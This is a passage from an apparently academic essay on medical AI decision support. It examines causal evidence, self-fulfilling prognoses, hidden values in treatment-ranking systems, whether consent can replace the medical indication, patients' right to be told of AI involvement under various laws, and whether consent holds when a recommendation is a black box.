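Machines already do much of the work of finding and applying evidence. AMIE's treatment plans, for example, followed guidelines more closely than the physicians' plans did. *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm* (Basile, Bolcato and colleagues, 2026) discusses what this could mean for orthopaedic surgery. A system could score surgery against conservative treatment for a worn knee and report how strong the evidence is for each. The paper criticises current tools because they select evidence poorly and may draw on outdated sources, but better tools could correct both faults.

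A more basic difficulty is that the causal ground requires a claim about what a treatment will do. In its statement on AI decision support, *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz*, the ethics commission attached to Germany's medical association warns against mistaking correlations for causes (Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer, 2021). Suppose hospital records show that patients who receive a powerful antibiotic die more often than others. The drug may be dangerous, or physicians may give it to the sickest patients. Software that has learned only to predict deaths cannot distinguish between these explanations. It may also identify patients at very high risk whom no available treatment would help.

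Randomised trials can separate these possibilities, and software can use their results. Physicians who rely on their own past cases face the same difficulty with less data. The causal ground therefore does not exclude machines, but it requires evidence that following their recommendations improves outcomes.

A system's agreement with physicians is not enough to show that it recommends the right treatment. The Zentrale Ethikkommission observes that the system and the physician may both be wrong, and that researchers would do better to compare patient outcomes under different treatments.

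Funer and Wiesing argue that since the rise of evidence-based medicine, physicians have judged treatments more by proof of benefit than by explanations of how they work. A system's unexplained recommendation can therefore help to justify a treatment if the system has been shown to work. Funer and Wiesing still value explanations, because these help physicians recognise patients to whom the general result does not apply.

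### Can a machine make the prognosis?

Software has an advantage in prognosis because it can draw on far more past cases than any physician has seen. Basile and colleagues describe systems that give a surgeon a precise figure for a patient's risk of infection, where surgeons used to speak of "high" or "low" risk. The surgeon can respond with a different antiseptic, a single room or closer follow-up, and can tell the patient the figure.

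Any forecast about an individual patient is uncertain. Dutzmann and colleagues say that a physician's experience and attitudes inevitably influence the prognosis, which gives some reason to prefer a well-tested calculation. The Zentrale Ethikkommission nevertheless considers prognostic systems especially contentious. The same disease can take very different courses, and a forecast of survival may influence whether physicians start or reduce treatment.

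That influence can make a prediction of a poor outcome come true. In the commission's example, a system trained on the outcomes of cancer patients predicts that a patient will do badly. The physicians therefore choose palliative care instead of trying to cure the disease, and the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose software forecasts death for 100 patients, 20 of whom would survive with intensive treatment. If physicians treat all 100 intensively, 20 survive and the forecast is right 80% of the time. If they believe the forecast and give only palliative care, all 100 die, and the forecast is right every time even though relying on it led to 20 avoidable deaths. If the developers then train the next version on these records, it will be even more likely to predict death for similar patients.

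Conversely, a warning that leads physicians to prevent a heart attack will look like a false alarm in the records. A later version of the system trained on those records may then underestimate the risk for the patients who need treatment.

Physicians can also make self-fulfilling forecasts. A pessimistic physician who stops treating a certain kind of patient will never see one recover. But physicians disagree, so somewhere a more hopeful colleague will treat such a patient and may show that the pessimist was wrong. If every hospital used the same software and followed it, there would be few such exceptions. The commission's example shows that this risk exists, but the commission gives no figures on how often any of this happens.

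Ordinary accuracy checks cannot reveal the problem, because they compare the forecast with what happened under the treatment the patient received. Researchers need to know what would have happened with more treatment. They can learn something about this from hospitals that do not use the software, or from patients whom physicians treated despite a bad forecast.

A time-limited trial of treatment can also help. Dutzmann and colleagues recommend one in intensive care when the prognosis is uncertain. Physicians treat for a fixed period and then check, against criteria they set beforehand, whether the goal is still achievable. The trial is meant to give the patient a fair chance, but its results would also test the software's forecast. A hospital could require such a trial before withdrawing treatment on the basis of a machine's forecast alone, at least where the forecast is uncertain and the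 treatment not too burdensome. This would partly make up for the lack of any consent requirement at that point.

### Can a machine do the weighing?

Once someone has supplied the weights for a treatment decision, a machine can calculate with them at least as well as a physician can. Judging by the threshold calculation, Basile and colleagues seem to claim too much when they write that a patient's work, family and personal needs "elude computational reasoning". The difficulty lies in where the weights come from, and a system may already contain some that nobody has mentioned.

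McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made this objection to Watson for Oncology, the IBM system whose American doses the Taiwanese oncologists had to correct. Watson ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survive without the disease. This is a reasonable goal, but not every patient shares it. Someone with advanced cancer may prefer a shorter life with less nausea and more time at home, and that preference had no effect on Watson's ranking.

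McDougall warns that the system may apply values the patient does not share, and that its users may take the ranking for a medical fact without noticing that it reflects any values. The result would be a return to paternalism, with "computer knows best" in place of "doctor knows best". The Zentrale Ethikkommission later raised the same concern as "computer paternalism".

McDougall's concern remains even though Watson only gave advice, and the physician and patient could still discuss the list and choose the third treatment instead of the first. Ezio Di Nucci debated her argument in the same journal, and Debrabander and Mertes (2021) returned to the dispute in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and that reacting to a finished list gives the patient a smaller part. The evidence on automation bias supports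 her concern, since people who see a recommendation first tend to move towards it. The distinction between advice and decision also offers no protection when software prescribes by itself.

McDougall's remedy is a system in which the patient would first say what matters to them, and the treatments would then be ranked accordingly. Watson could not do this, but current language models can easily hold such a conversation, so the objection now applies to particular designs more than to machines in general.

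Asking patients about their preferences is easier than using the answers properly. Few people know whether they consider a bleed twice or three times as bad as a stroke, and their answer may depend on how the question is worded. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that even experts have no agreed method for determining a treatment threshold. A system could also ask about a patient's preferences and then make the same recommendation regardless. Developers can test for this by giving it the same case with different preferences. In the sore throat case, with a 15% probability of infection, the recommendation should change when the patient's weight on harm triples.

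Another approach is to predict what a patient would want, which could help when the patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. In 2022 Andrea Ferrario and colleagues published a paper on the ethics of using algorithms to predict preferences about the goals of care. Such a prediction might be more accurate than a relative's guess, but it would rest largely on what similar people have wanted, and the patient may be an exception. If the patient can speak, it is better to ask. A prediction may still be useful then, for instance by alerting a physician that many people in this situation decline the operation.

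Physicians impose values too. The tuberculosis paper notes that the threshold varies with how individual clinicians weigh risks and benefits. A surgeon's abilities can also affect the indication. Basile and colleagues note that a surgeon who lacks skill in keyhole joint surgery may propose something else. Guidelines can also contain unstated values. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that many guidelines sort patients into high, intermediate and low risk of another blood clot, but that it was unclear how the cut-offs had been chosen.

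Hidden values in software should therefore be compared with hidden values in physicians. Patients can avoid relying on one physician's values by consulting another, whereas a second clinic may use the same software. But researchers can run software on thousands of test cases to find out which values its recommendations reflect, and developers can then correct it everywhere at once, which is not possible with physicians. McDougall's objection is a good reason to demand such tests and to ask patients about their goals before any recommendation appears, but not to leave the weighing to physicians who do not ask either.

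### Whether consent could replace the indication

If the indication depends so heavily on the patient's values, then arguably the patient's informed choice should settle the matter. Dutzmann and colleagues name two German jurists who lean toward this view. Huber proposed in 2020 to treat informed consent as an equivalent of the indication. In a 2021 commentary on the German Civil Code, Gutmann assessed the physician-patient relationship entirely in terms of the patient's basic rights. Critics call the indication a rubber concept that physicians can stretch to justify limiting treatment on their own authority.

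The criticism has some force. A physician who says "not indicated" may mean that a treatment cannot work, or that it might work but is not worth it. The patient may reasonably disagree with the second judgment, but the phrase makes both sound like expert findings.

But consent cannot fully replace the indication. Without an indication to narrow the choice, a physician would have to explain every conceivable treatment or choose among them by some other standard. Gutmann concedes that the indication matters indirectly for professional standards, which weakens the case for replacing it, because somebody must still judge whether a treatment meets those standards. German law also still relies on the indication. For example, when patients cannot speak for themselves, the physician must first examine which measure is indicated, given their overall condition and prognosis, and then discuss it with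 their representative.

Dutzmann and colleagues also fear that treatment by request would make care depend more on a patient's wealth and social position. Patients who know how to insist would get more, though not necessarily better, treatment.

As a compromise based on the treatment threshold, physicians could call a treatment "not indicated" only if no plausible set of values would justify it, and leave the middle range of cases to the patient. In the sore-throat example, if the probability of infection were 1%, an antibiotic would make sense only for someone who gave its harm about a tenth of the usual weight. If the probability were 60%, it would make sense for anyone unless they weighed the harm at least 15 times as heavily as usual. Between these extremes, ordinary differences between patients determine whether the antibiotic makes sense.

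The Bundesärztekammer already tells physicians to ask first whether they and the patient agree on the goal of treatment. It also insists that this attention to the individual is not the same as consent. A patient can help set the goal and still refuse the treatment that would achieve it.

Medical chatbots may strengthen the argument that consent alone can justify treatment, because they reduce the gap in knowledge between patient and physician. A patient who has discussed her case with a good system is less likely to accept a useless operation. But she has then relied on the software's assessment of whether the operation is justified. That assessment is a second indication, so her consent has not replaced the indication.

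### If a machine issues the indication

The Zentrale Ethikkommission argued in 2021 that AI systems cannot decide anything because they lack consciousness and do not understand language. Whether this is right makes little practical difference to a patient. When Utah's app sends an acne prescription to a pharmacy before any physician has seen the case, the software has in effect established the indication.

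A physician who is still involved may disagree with the software. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation receives a software result that an anticoagulant is indicated, but her physician thinks she is too likely to bleed. At present she cannot demand the drug, because the physician's judgement determines what is indicated. If the software's output determined this instead, the physician would be refusing an indicated treatment and would need another reason to refuse it.

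Conscience would rarely give a physician grounds to refuse a treatment. Funer and Wiesing distinguish a physician's professional judgement from the personal freedom to refuse certain lawful interventions, such as abortion, and they expect AI not to affect this freedom. But a physician who objects to anticoagulants because of the risk of bleeding does so on medical rather than moral grounds, and that objection matters only if the physician's professional judgement still counts.

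Funer and Wiesing think that a physician sometimes has a duty, not just a right, to depart from the software's recommendation. This can be hard in practice, and they cite an observation from other fields that people often need more and better evidence to challenge an algorithm's output than went into producing it. They warn that recommendations could become "quasi-commands" unless the law protects physicians who disagree. Basile and colleagues expect that surgeons will need stronger reasons to depart from recommendations as systems improve.

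Some of that pressure is reasonable. If a system has been shown to choose better than physicians do, a physician's disagreement alone is not an adequate reason to withhold a treatment it recommends. Knowing that the woman has been taking ibuprofen is a much better reason, because the software may not have that information. A sensible rule would let physicians decline for a stated reason that applies to the particular patient, who could then challenge the refusal by taking that reason to another physician.

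According to Dutzmann and colleagues, German professional rules forbid physicians to take instructions from non-physicians on medical decisions. A hospital would probably violate this rule if its managers ordered physicians to treat whenever the software recommended it. Asking physicians to explain in writing each time they departed from the software's recommendation would probably be allowed, although a busy physician might follow the software in either case.

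When an autonomous system prescribes, no physician is there to decline a request. Part of the traditional argument for refusal, that it wrongs physicians to make them prescribe against their judgement, does not apply to software, which cannot be wronged. There are still good reasons for the system to refuse some requests, namely to protect the patient from useless or harmful treatment and to protect resources that others need. But a patient whose request is refused should be able to reach a physician, because there is no other safeguard against a wrong refusal.

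A company may also have a financial interest in approving treatment. The Bundesärztekammer wrote its statement because many German hospitals were paying physicians bonuses for treating more cases, which tempted them to interpret indications a little too broadly. It quotes the legal scholars Hart and Hubig, who consider unjustified treatment resulting from such a conflict of interest both a treatment error and an organisational failure. Doctronic charges for each renewal, and its co-founder has said the company can tune its software to approve more requests.

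A physician swayed by a bonus misjudges one patient at a time, whereas a developer who lowers a treatment threshold from 9% to 7% changes the indication for every patient whose probability lies between those values. None of those patients would notice. A regulator could require companies to disclose such thresholds and to have physicians without a financial interest approve any change. For an autonomous system, that approval would be one of the few points where physicians still helped decide what is indicated.

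## What patients must be told about the machine's part in their care

Even if physicians approve an app's treatment thresholds, the patient must still consent to the treatment, and her consent is valid only if she knows the facts that matter to her decision. Physicians have long had to explain a treatment's purpose, risks and alternatives. It is less clear whether they must also tell her that software helped choose it.

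### What makes consent valid

Ethicists and lawyers usually divide informed consent into five elements. The patient must have the capacity to decide, and must decide voluntarily. The physician must disclose the relevant information, and the patient must understand it. The patient must then make a decision and communicate it. *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* adds that the wording has to suit the patient's background, and that age, illness and medicines can affect capacity.

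*Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* traces the term "informed consent" to lawsuits over harm to patients from whom physicians had withheld information. According to Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a patient who brings such a lawsuit under American law must prove that the physician failed to disclose a risk the law required physicians to disclose, that the risk materialised, that a properly informed patient would have decided differently, and that no exception, such as an emergency, applied. A patient who has come to no harm will therefore usually have no claim if she later finds out that software chose her drug.

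American states divide about evenly between two tests of what a physician must disclose. The older test, which the Supreme Court of Kansas set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), requires physicians to disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose in the same circumstances. The other comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon had not told a young man that back surgery could paralyse him. It requires physicians to disclose material information, meaning anything a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding about treatment.

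Some countries also consider the individual patient. In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang (2026) describes an Australian standard that requires physicians to volunteer what an average patient would need to know, as well as what matters to the particular patient. A concert pianist, for example, needs to hear about even a small risk to the hands.

### One patient, three levels of automation

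The case of the woman with atrial fibrillation illustrates the two tests. At the first level, her physician reads the heart tracing, weighs the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding and proposes an anticoagulant, while software in the background confirms the heart rhythm. At the second level, the software makes the diagnosis and recommends the drug, and the physician agrees after a glance. At the third level, an app diagnoses and prescribes without a physician seeing the case first.

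At the first level, neither test is likely to require the physician to mention the software. Cohen notes that physicians also draw on half-remembered lectures, habits from their training, journal articles and their last thirty patients, and that nobody expects them to recite all this. A reasonable patient wants to hear about risks such as stroke and bleeding. This might change if a patient asked whether software was involved and the physician falsely denied it, since a few American courts have allowed claims against physicians who misstated their credentials when asked.

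The reasonable-physician test gives little guidance at the second level because it depends on what physicians customarily tell patients, and there is hardly any custom yet. If most physicians didn't mention the software, saying nothing about it would be lawful under the test.

Under the reasonable-patient test, the woman has a better argument, which Cohen builds from cases about substitute surgeons. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey man had asked for a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two colleagues operated while that urologist was off duty. The court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. Cohen imagines a patient who books a famous diagnostician but is secretly diagnosed by a junior colleague. The comparison with software is stronger the more automatically the physician adopts the software's answer. But the real cases concerned surgery, where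 patients have more reason to expect that the person they chose will do the work, and Cohen doubts that these cases would persuade a court.

At the third level, the machine fully replaces the physician. A reasonable patient would want to know that no physician will review her case before she receives a prescription, partly because this affects what she does next. She may assume that someone has checked the prescription against her records. If she knows that nobody has, she has a reason to mention that she takes ibuprofen or to call her own physician.

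She might still lose in court because some states, including Pennsylvania, limit the legal duty of informed consent to surgery and other invasive procedures, which doesn't cover prescriptions. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, Kiener (2020) argues that physicians may have a wider duty to warn patients of possible harm even where consent is not required.

### Reasons for telling patients

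On Kiener's account, a physician must disclose a risk if it is serious enough and likely enough, judged by what a reasonable person and the particular patient would care about. Kiener thinks three risks of black-box systems can meet this standard: cyberattacks, bias, and a mismatch between the system's built-in assumptions and the patient's situation.

Kiener worries most about cyberattacks that change the software's input rather than the software itself. By altering a few pixels in a scan, an attacker can make the software label benign tissue as malignant with more than 99% confidence. Several American courts have held that physicians need to disclose only risks "inherent" in a procedure, which would seem to exclude criminal attacks. Kiener replies that the software works normally during such an attack, so the weakness is inherent in the procedure.

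In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) considers the risk of attacks using altered images exaggerated. The most likely motive for such attacks is insurance fraud, and simple detectors are very good at telling altered images from genuine ones. Hospitals also do not warn patients about ransomware, which has already shut down operating theatres. This comparison is persuasive, because a patient could do nothing useful with a warning about altered images, however much of the decision the software makes.

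Bias is a more serious concern. In an example Kiener cites, Black women with breast cancer are less likely than white women to be tested for high-risk mutations, although they carry a similar risk. Software that learns from the test results may therefore misjudge Black patients. *Race in the Machine* argues that legal and ethical standards are themselves racially unjust if they do not require that people of colour be told about such systems.

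Hatherley replies that physicians have biases too and nobody asks them to disclose those. Hatherley adds that people often distrust algorithms, so clinicians may be more likely to act on their own prejudices than on the software's. This reply depends on a clinician who can reject the software's answer, but the clinician barely looks at that answer at the second level and is absent at the third.

Hatherley answers more generally that a hospital should fix an unsafe system or stop using it, instead of asking patients to accept the danger. That is right about serious faults, but even good drugs have risks that nobody can remove, and physicians disclose those.

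Cohen suggests a narrower duty that avoids much of this dispute. Physicians could tell patients when software probably works less well for their group, but still better than the alternative. This would be like telling a patient that doctors have tested a cancer drug only on a different cancer. The warning would let patients ask for a second reading. The proposal's weakness is that developers often do not know which groups their software serves badly.

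A second argument for disclosure is that the goals built into an AI system may differ from the patient's. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that consent to an AI treatment recommendation requires telling patients about the AI's part in it, because not telling them is likely to interfere with their choice. For example, DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses meant to keep blood sugar under good control. Strict control makes dangerously low blood sugar more likely, and some patients would prefer slightly higher levels to avoid that risk.

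Hatherley, who gives this example, answers that a textbook recommending the same dose contains the same value judgement, and that a physician who knows the software's goal can discuss it with the patient. This suggests that the patient needs to hear about the goal more than about the software. If the physician tells her "This dose is meant to keep your blood sugar under strict control, but it makes low blood sugar more likely", she can decide whether she accepts that risk, which she can't do if she hears only "I used AI". At the second level, the physician may not know the goal well enough to explain it, and at the third, the app has to explain it.

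The third argument is about trust. Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) says that patients should know how and why a recommendation was reached, and that working with an AI model is unlike looking up a journal article. A report for the Council of Europe suggests that software that interprets scans may be different in kind from the charts and models that physicians use without telling patients. It says that AI systems dealing directly with patients should identify themselves, but calls it "a more difficult question" whether clinicians should disclose every use of AI.

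Cohen compares relying on a machine's diagnosis to relying on a mentor's, which is a closer comparison than relying on a journal article. A young physician phones a senior mentor, who says the diagnosis is wrong and names another. The young physician does not quite see why but trusts the mentor, and gives the patient the new diagnosis without mentioning the call. Cohen is unsure whether this betrays the patient's trust. Many patients would probably forgive it because a physician they chose decided whom to believe, but that reason is weaker if a hospital or insurer decided for the physician.

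### Reasons against a general duty

Cohen concludes that American law does not generally require physicians to disclose that AI helped them reach a recommendation, and that it would be hard to extend the law that far. The main reason, which also decides the first level, is that physicians do not disclose their other aids. This reason weakens as the machine's share of the care grows. An app that prescribes by itself is not an aid to a physician who never saw the patient.

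Cohen also warns against telling patients too much. So many things might have influenced a physician that a patient who hears all of them may miss what matters. A hospital could add a sentence to its forms about "supervised and unsupervised machine learning", but few patients would understand what it meant for them. This objection applies at every level, but at the third the essential message is only that a computer is deciding, that no physician will check the decision first, and that the patient can ask for a physician to do so.

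Hatherley's most important objection is that notices can shift blame. A hospital that uses poor software can answer a complaint by pointing out that the patient knew about it. The notice may also make careless use look respectable, since the clinician appears to have done what was necessary. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, likewise want ethicists to separate respect for a patient's choice from the duties to do good and to be fair.

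Telling patients about the machine's part in their care can be used to shift responsibility onto them. This danger grows as the machine does more, because a company whose app decides alone has the most to gain from the shift. But patients' need to know grows too. The law can require this notice but give it no effect on liability, since knowing that an app is prescribing does not mean agreeing to a negligent prescription.

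Disclosure can also mislead. Patients who distrust good software simply because it is software may reject advice that would help them. A bare notice that "we use AI" also describes all three levels equally well, so the woman could not tell from it whether her physician had read the tracing.

Hatherley rejects a duty to disclose but discusses only systems that advise clinicians and are "locked", meaning they do not change after approval, so the rejection does not cover the third level. Cohen would support disclosure when a hospital's policy or an insurer's payment rules restrict the physician's freedom to depart from the software, or when the physician lacks good grounds, such as trial results or a regulator's review, for believing the software is right. Either situation can occur while a physician is still formally in charge.

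### What patients want, and how they react

Patients interviewed at length disagree about what they need to be told about AI's part in their care. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared the physician to a plumber, whom he would not ask about tools. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. The physicians also disagreed. Many participants in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart care, thought openness about AI was essential to trust, but some patients cared only about the result. Interviews like these show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is.

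In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 experiment with 1,276 adults, people rated a physician less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic if the description mentioned any use of AI. Their average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 points when AI was not mentioned, 3.16 when the physician used it for diagnosis and 3.32 when the physician used it only for administration. The differences between the kinds of AI were not significant. This suggests that people were reacting largely to the word "AI", since administrative software has little to do with whether a diagnosis is right.

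Another experiment found that the amount of AI a physician uses did affect people's trust. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, randomly assigned adults to one of four descriptions of a physician. According to the summary in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, trust and willingness to seek care among 1,762 people were highest for the physician described as not using AI and lowest for the one described as using it "extensively".

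The same paper describes an older experiment by Longoni and colleagues that offered people a free diagnosis of their stress. Enrollment was 40% when a human clinician would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would. Both groups had the same information about accuracy, so the computer's performance does not explain the difference.

These results weaken one of Hatherley's arguments. Some scholars hold that AI use is material because many patients would change their decision if they knew of it. Hatherley replied in 2024 that people had shown aversion to algorithms but not to the clinicians who use them. The two experiments from 2025 did find aversion to such clinicians, although participants answered questions about seeing an imaginary physician, not about consenting to a treatment.

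Hatherley's other reply still stands. Patients are not entitled to know something just because they would react to it. In a homophobic society, many patients might leave a physician on learning that the physician was gay, but that would not create a duty to tell them. A preference for a human over equally accurate software may be a poor reason to refuse treatment, but wanting to know whether anyone has checked the software's answer is much more reasonable.

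Patients' reactions to disclosure may also change. In these experiments, the physician who used AI was competing with one who apparently did not. If every physician used AI and said so, patients would have less reason to avoid any one of them. Cohen notes that patients' reactions depend on how common they think the technology is, which depends partly on whether the law requires physicians to mention it.

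### What the law now requires

Legislators have gone further than American courts probably would. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. The state's House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, also requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a health service or treatment by the day care begins or, in an emergency, as soon as they reasonably can.

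California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must disclose the use of AI and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

In Texas, the woman's physician would have to disclose diagnostic software at the first level, where Cohen sees no duty to do so. In California, Assembly Bill 3030 would not require the physician to mention it even at the second level. The physician could also read a message drafted entirely by software and send it to her without a notice. This exemption rests on the assumption that a physician's review makes the software's part unimportant, but the supervising physicians in the g-AMIE experiment left much of the system's work unchanged.

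Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, requires disclosure when a patient deals directly with an AI system. This covers a chatbot but not software that only the physician uses. Italy goes further, since Article 7 of its Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care.

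The Act also requires that people be told when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them (Article 26), and gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions with serious effects (Article 86). Both articles cover only listed uses, which include emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so most diagnostic software falls outside them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends something between the Italian and Californian approaches. Patients should generally know when AI meaningfully influences their diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or counselling, when they are dealing with a chatbot, and when their data will be used for purposes beyond ordinary care. An algorithm that runs in the background does not need a separate signed consent form.

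The clause about data can matter even if the software does not influence treatment. Zhang describes a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare in California over a tool that recorded consultations and drafted the notes. The plaintiffs allege that the tool sent recordings to an outside company without adequate consent, possibly affecting more than 100,000 patients.

### A Chinese proposal to match the duty to the system

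Chinese law already requires two levels of disclosure. Under Article 1219 of the Civil Code, medical staff must always explain the patient's condition and the measures they are taking. For surgery, special examinations and special treatments, they must also explain risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. Special examinations and treatments include those that are risky, experimental or very expensive.

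These rules do not specify what to tell a patient about AI. Zhang therefore proposes sorting systems into four types by how independently the software decides and how much it changes the relationship between physician and patient. Zhang also links disclosure to liability.

| Type | Zhang's example | What the patient should learn | Who would mainly answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that turns speech into medical records | At most, a routine mention | The physician |
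| Advisor | Software that distinguishes types of stroke on brain scans | That AI took part, and why the physician accepted or rejected its advice | The physician for the decision, the developer for defects |
| Collaborative | Intensive-care system that proposes treatment, which a pump delivers once a physician confirms | How physician and AI decide together, and what remains uncertain | Largely the patient, if properly informed |
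| Autonomous | Surgical robot that operates alone in defined situations | Which decisions the AI makes alone, with its risks and limits; the patient must specifically authorise this | The patient if the AI stayed within the authorisation, the developer if it did not |

The disclosure column sensibly requires little for dictation software and the most where no physician makes the decision. It is more specific than a notice that merely mentions AI. It would also discourage what Zhang calls defensive disclosure, in which physicians recite every technical detail to protect themselves and the patient understands none of it.

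The column on liability is much harder to defend, because it turns Hatherley's fear into a rule. Patients would have to bear more of the harm when the hospital informed them better. Zhang's own example of a collaborative system comes from intensive care, where many patients are too ill to follow an explanation, let alone take responsibility for the outcome. Legislators could adopt the duties to inform without the liability column.

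### Patients who do not know the system is there

Brown and Yamoah argue that in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, nobody has the task of telling patients about the machine's part in their care. Participants in the debate have so far assumed that somebody is in a position to do this. Consent requires patients to understand what is being done to them and by what means. A patient who does not know that software made the diagnosis cannot refuse it, question it or ask for a human to check it.

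In Tanzania's tuberculosis programmes, patients do not learn that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong. In Zambia, researchers carefully tested the accuracy of software for eye disease and tuberculosis, but the published studies do not cover what patients knew. In Ghana, people describe their symptoms to chatbots on their phones, and the reply may be their main reason for seeing a clinician or staying at home.

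Brown and Yamoah want every patient to be told, in plain words and in their own language, that a computer analysed their data, that it works from patterns in earlier data, and that they can ask for a person to review the result. A health worker could say this in a few sentences, or a phone could display it. Some patients, especially in cities, will guess that they are dealing with AI, but Brown and Yamoah argue that protection should not depend on how much a patient knows about technology.

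Patients can validly consent to a blood test without knowing how the laboratory analyses their blood, but a clinician usually receives the result and decides what it means for them. In the Tanzanian programmes, there may be no clinician to do this.

A right to human review may mean little in a district without a radiologist, but the notice can still help patients there if it includes instructions on what to do. If the software finds no tuberculosis in a man with a persistent cough, he should be told that it can miss the disease and that he should come back if the cough continues. His family also has an interest in his knowing this, because he could infect them if the result is wrong.

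Brown and Yamoah offer their principles as hypotheses and have no data on what patients in these programmes understand. There is also little reason to assume that the truth would frighten patients away. Cohen cites a 2017 survey of more than 11,000 people in several countries, in which 69% of Nigerian respondents and 27% of British respondents said they would let a robot perform major surgery on them if studies showed that it did better than a doctor.

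## Whether consent is valid when no one can explain the recommendation

If a patient with atrial fibrillation learns that software recommended her anticoagulant and asks why, her physician may not know. Many diagnostic systems are black boxes, meaning that their users, and sometimes their makers, cannot trace how the input led to the output. A deep neural network may contain millions of numerical weights, and a physician could not learn from reading them why it labelled one skin lesion malignant and another benign.

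This seems to threaten her consent, by the following argument:

1. Consent is valid only if the patient understands what matters to the choice.
2. She understands what matters only if someone can give her the reasons for the recommendation.
3. If a black box made the recommendation, nobody can give her the reasons.
4. Her consent is therefore not valid.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Gerdes (2025) holds a strong version of the second, that people can make an informed decision only if they can understand how the model arrived at its output. Gerdes warns that without this understanding, the result could be a double paternalism, in which the physician follows software nobody understands and the patient then follows the physician.

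### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Ordinary medicine gives good reason to doubt premise 2. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. If valid consent required a full explanation, none of those patients gave valid consent, which is hard to believe.

Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A woman who agreed to the operation could have heard a clear reason for it, but she lacked evidence about results, and clinical trials later showed that the reason was false.

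The comparison with lithium is imperfect. A psychiatrist who cannot say how lithium works can still say that a particular patient should take it because the patient has bipolar disorder and lithium has helped others with the condition. With a black box, the physician may be unable to say why it recommended a treatment for this patient. Physicians cannot always fully explain their own recommendations either. One who lowers a dose because a patient "seems frail" is drawing on half-remembered cases, and an equally good colleague might not lower it. But the patient can ask what made her seem frail and challenge the judgment, for example by saying that she walks five miles a day.

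Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also reject premise 2 if "reasons" means the workings of the algorithm. In their view, people may believe a system's result if the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can follow that process. They look for four signs of reliability: checks of the system against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results depend on quirks of the model, its record of success and failure, and the judgement of experts. If software that calculates chemotherapy doses does well on all four, the staff have good reason to believe its next dose is right. Opening the black box with a program that explains the output would not remove the need for trust, because people would have to trust that program too.

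They do not say how reliable a system must be, and a good record in one hospital may not carry over to another. Reliability also depends on the decision the system is used for. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict who would die of pneumonia, and it ranked people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The ranking was correct for patients who would receive that care, but it would have been unsafe to send someone with asthma home because of it. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Another remedy, which does not require a readable model, is to use a system only for the exact decision on which it has been tested.

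Physicians who are justified in believing an algorithm's output can still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of software that detects a raised risk of a dangerous blood infection in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the software and put safety first. The parents need to hear about the dangers of waiting and of the drugs, which even a perfect account of the algorithm would not cover. Durán and Jongsma therefore think that physicians must be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but need not be able to explain how the algorithm works.

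### When the physician and the software disagree

Opacity is more harmful when the physician and the software disagree. Suppose a dermatologist is 80% confident that a rash is one disease, and the software assigns an 80% probability to another. If a colleague disagreed, the dermatologist could ask what they had seen, and either might change their mind. A black box gives only its probability, which may not be comparable to the dermatologist's because neural networks are often overconfident. A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

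The dermatologist then has to decide whether to follow the software, but has no good basis for the decision. Following it may feel safer, because a mistake is easier to defend if the software made it too. De Boer and Kudina add that physicians may lose the confidence to disagree if people come to regard such systems as objective. If the physician defers to the software, the patient would receive a recommendation that the physician cannot justify and may not believe.

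This is the best case for premise 3, but it does not show that consent is impossible. Patients already make valid choices when two specialists disagree and neither can persuade the other, provided the patients know about the disagreement. The dermatologist can tell the patient what each diagnosis would mean, how often the software has been right about such rashes, and whether a biopsy would show which diagnosis is correct. Consent is much more likely to be invalid if the dermatologist quietly adopts the software's answer and presents it as a personal judgement.

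### Three things to explain

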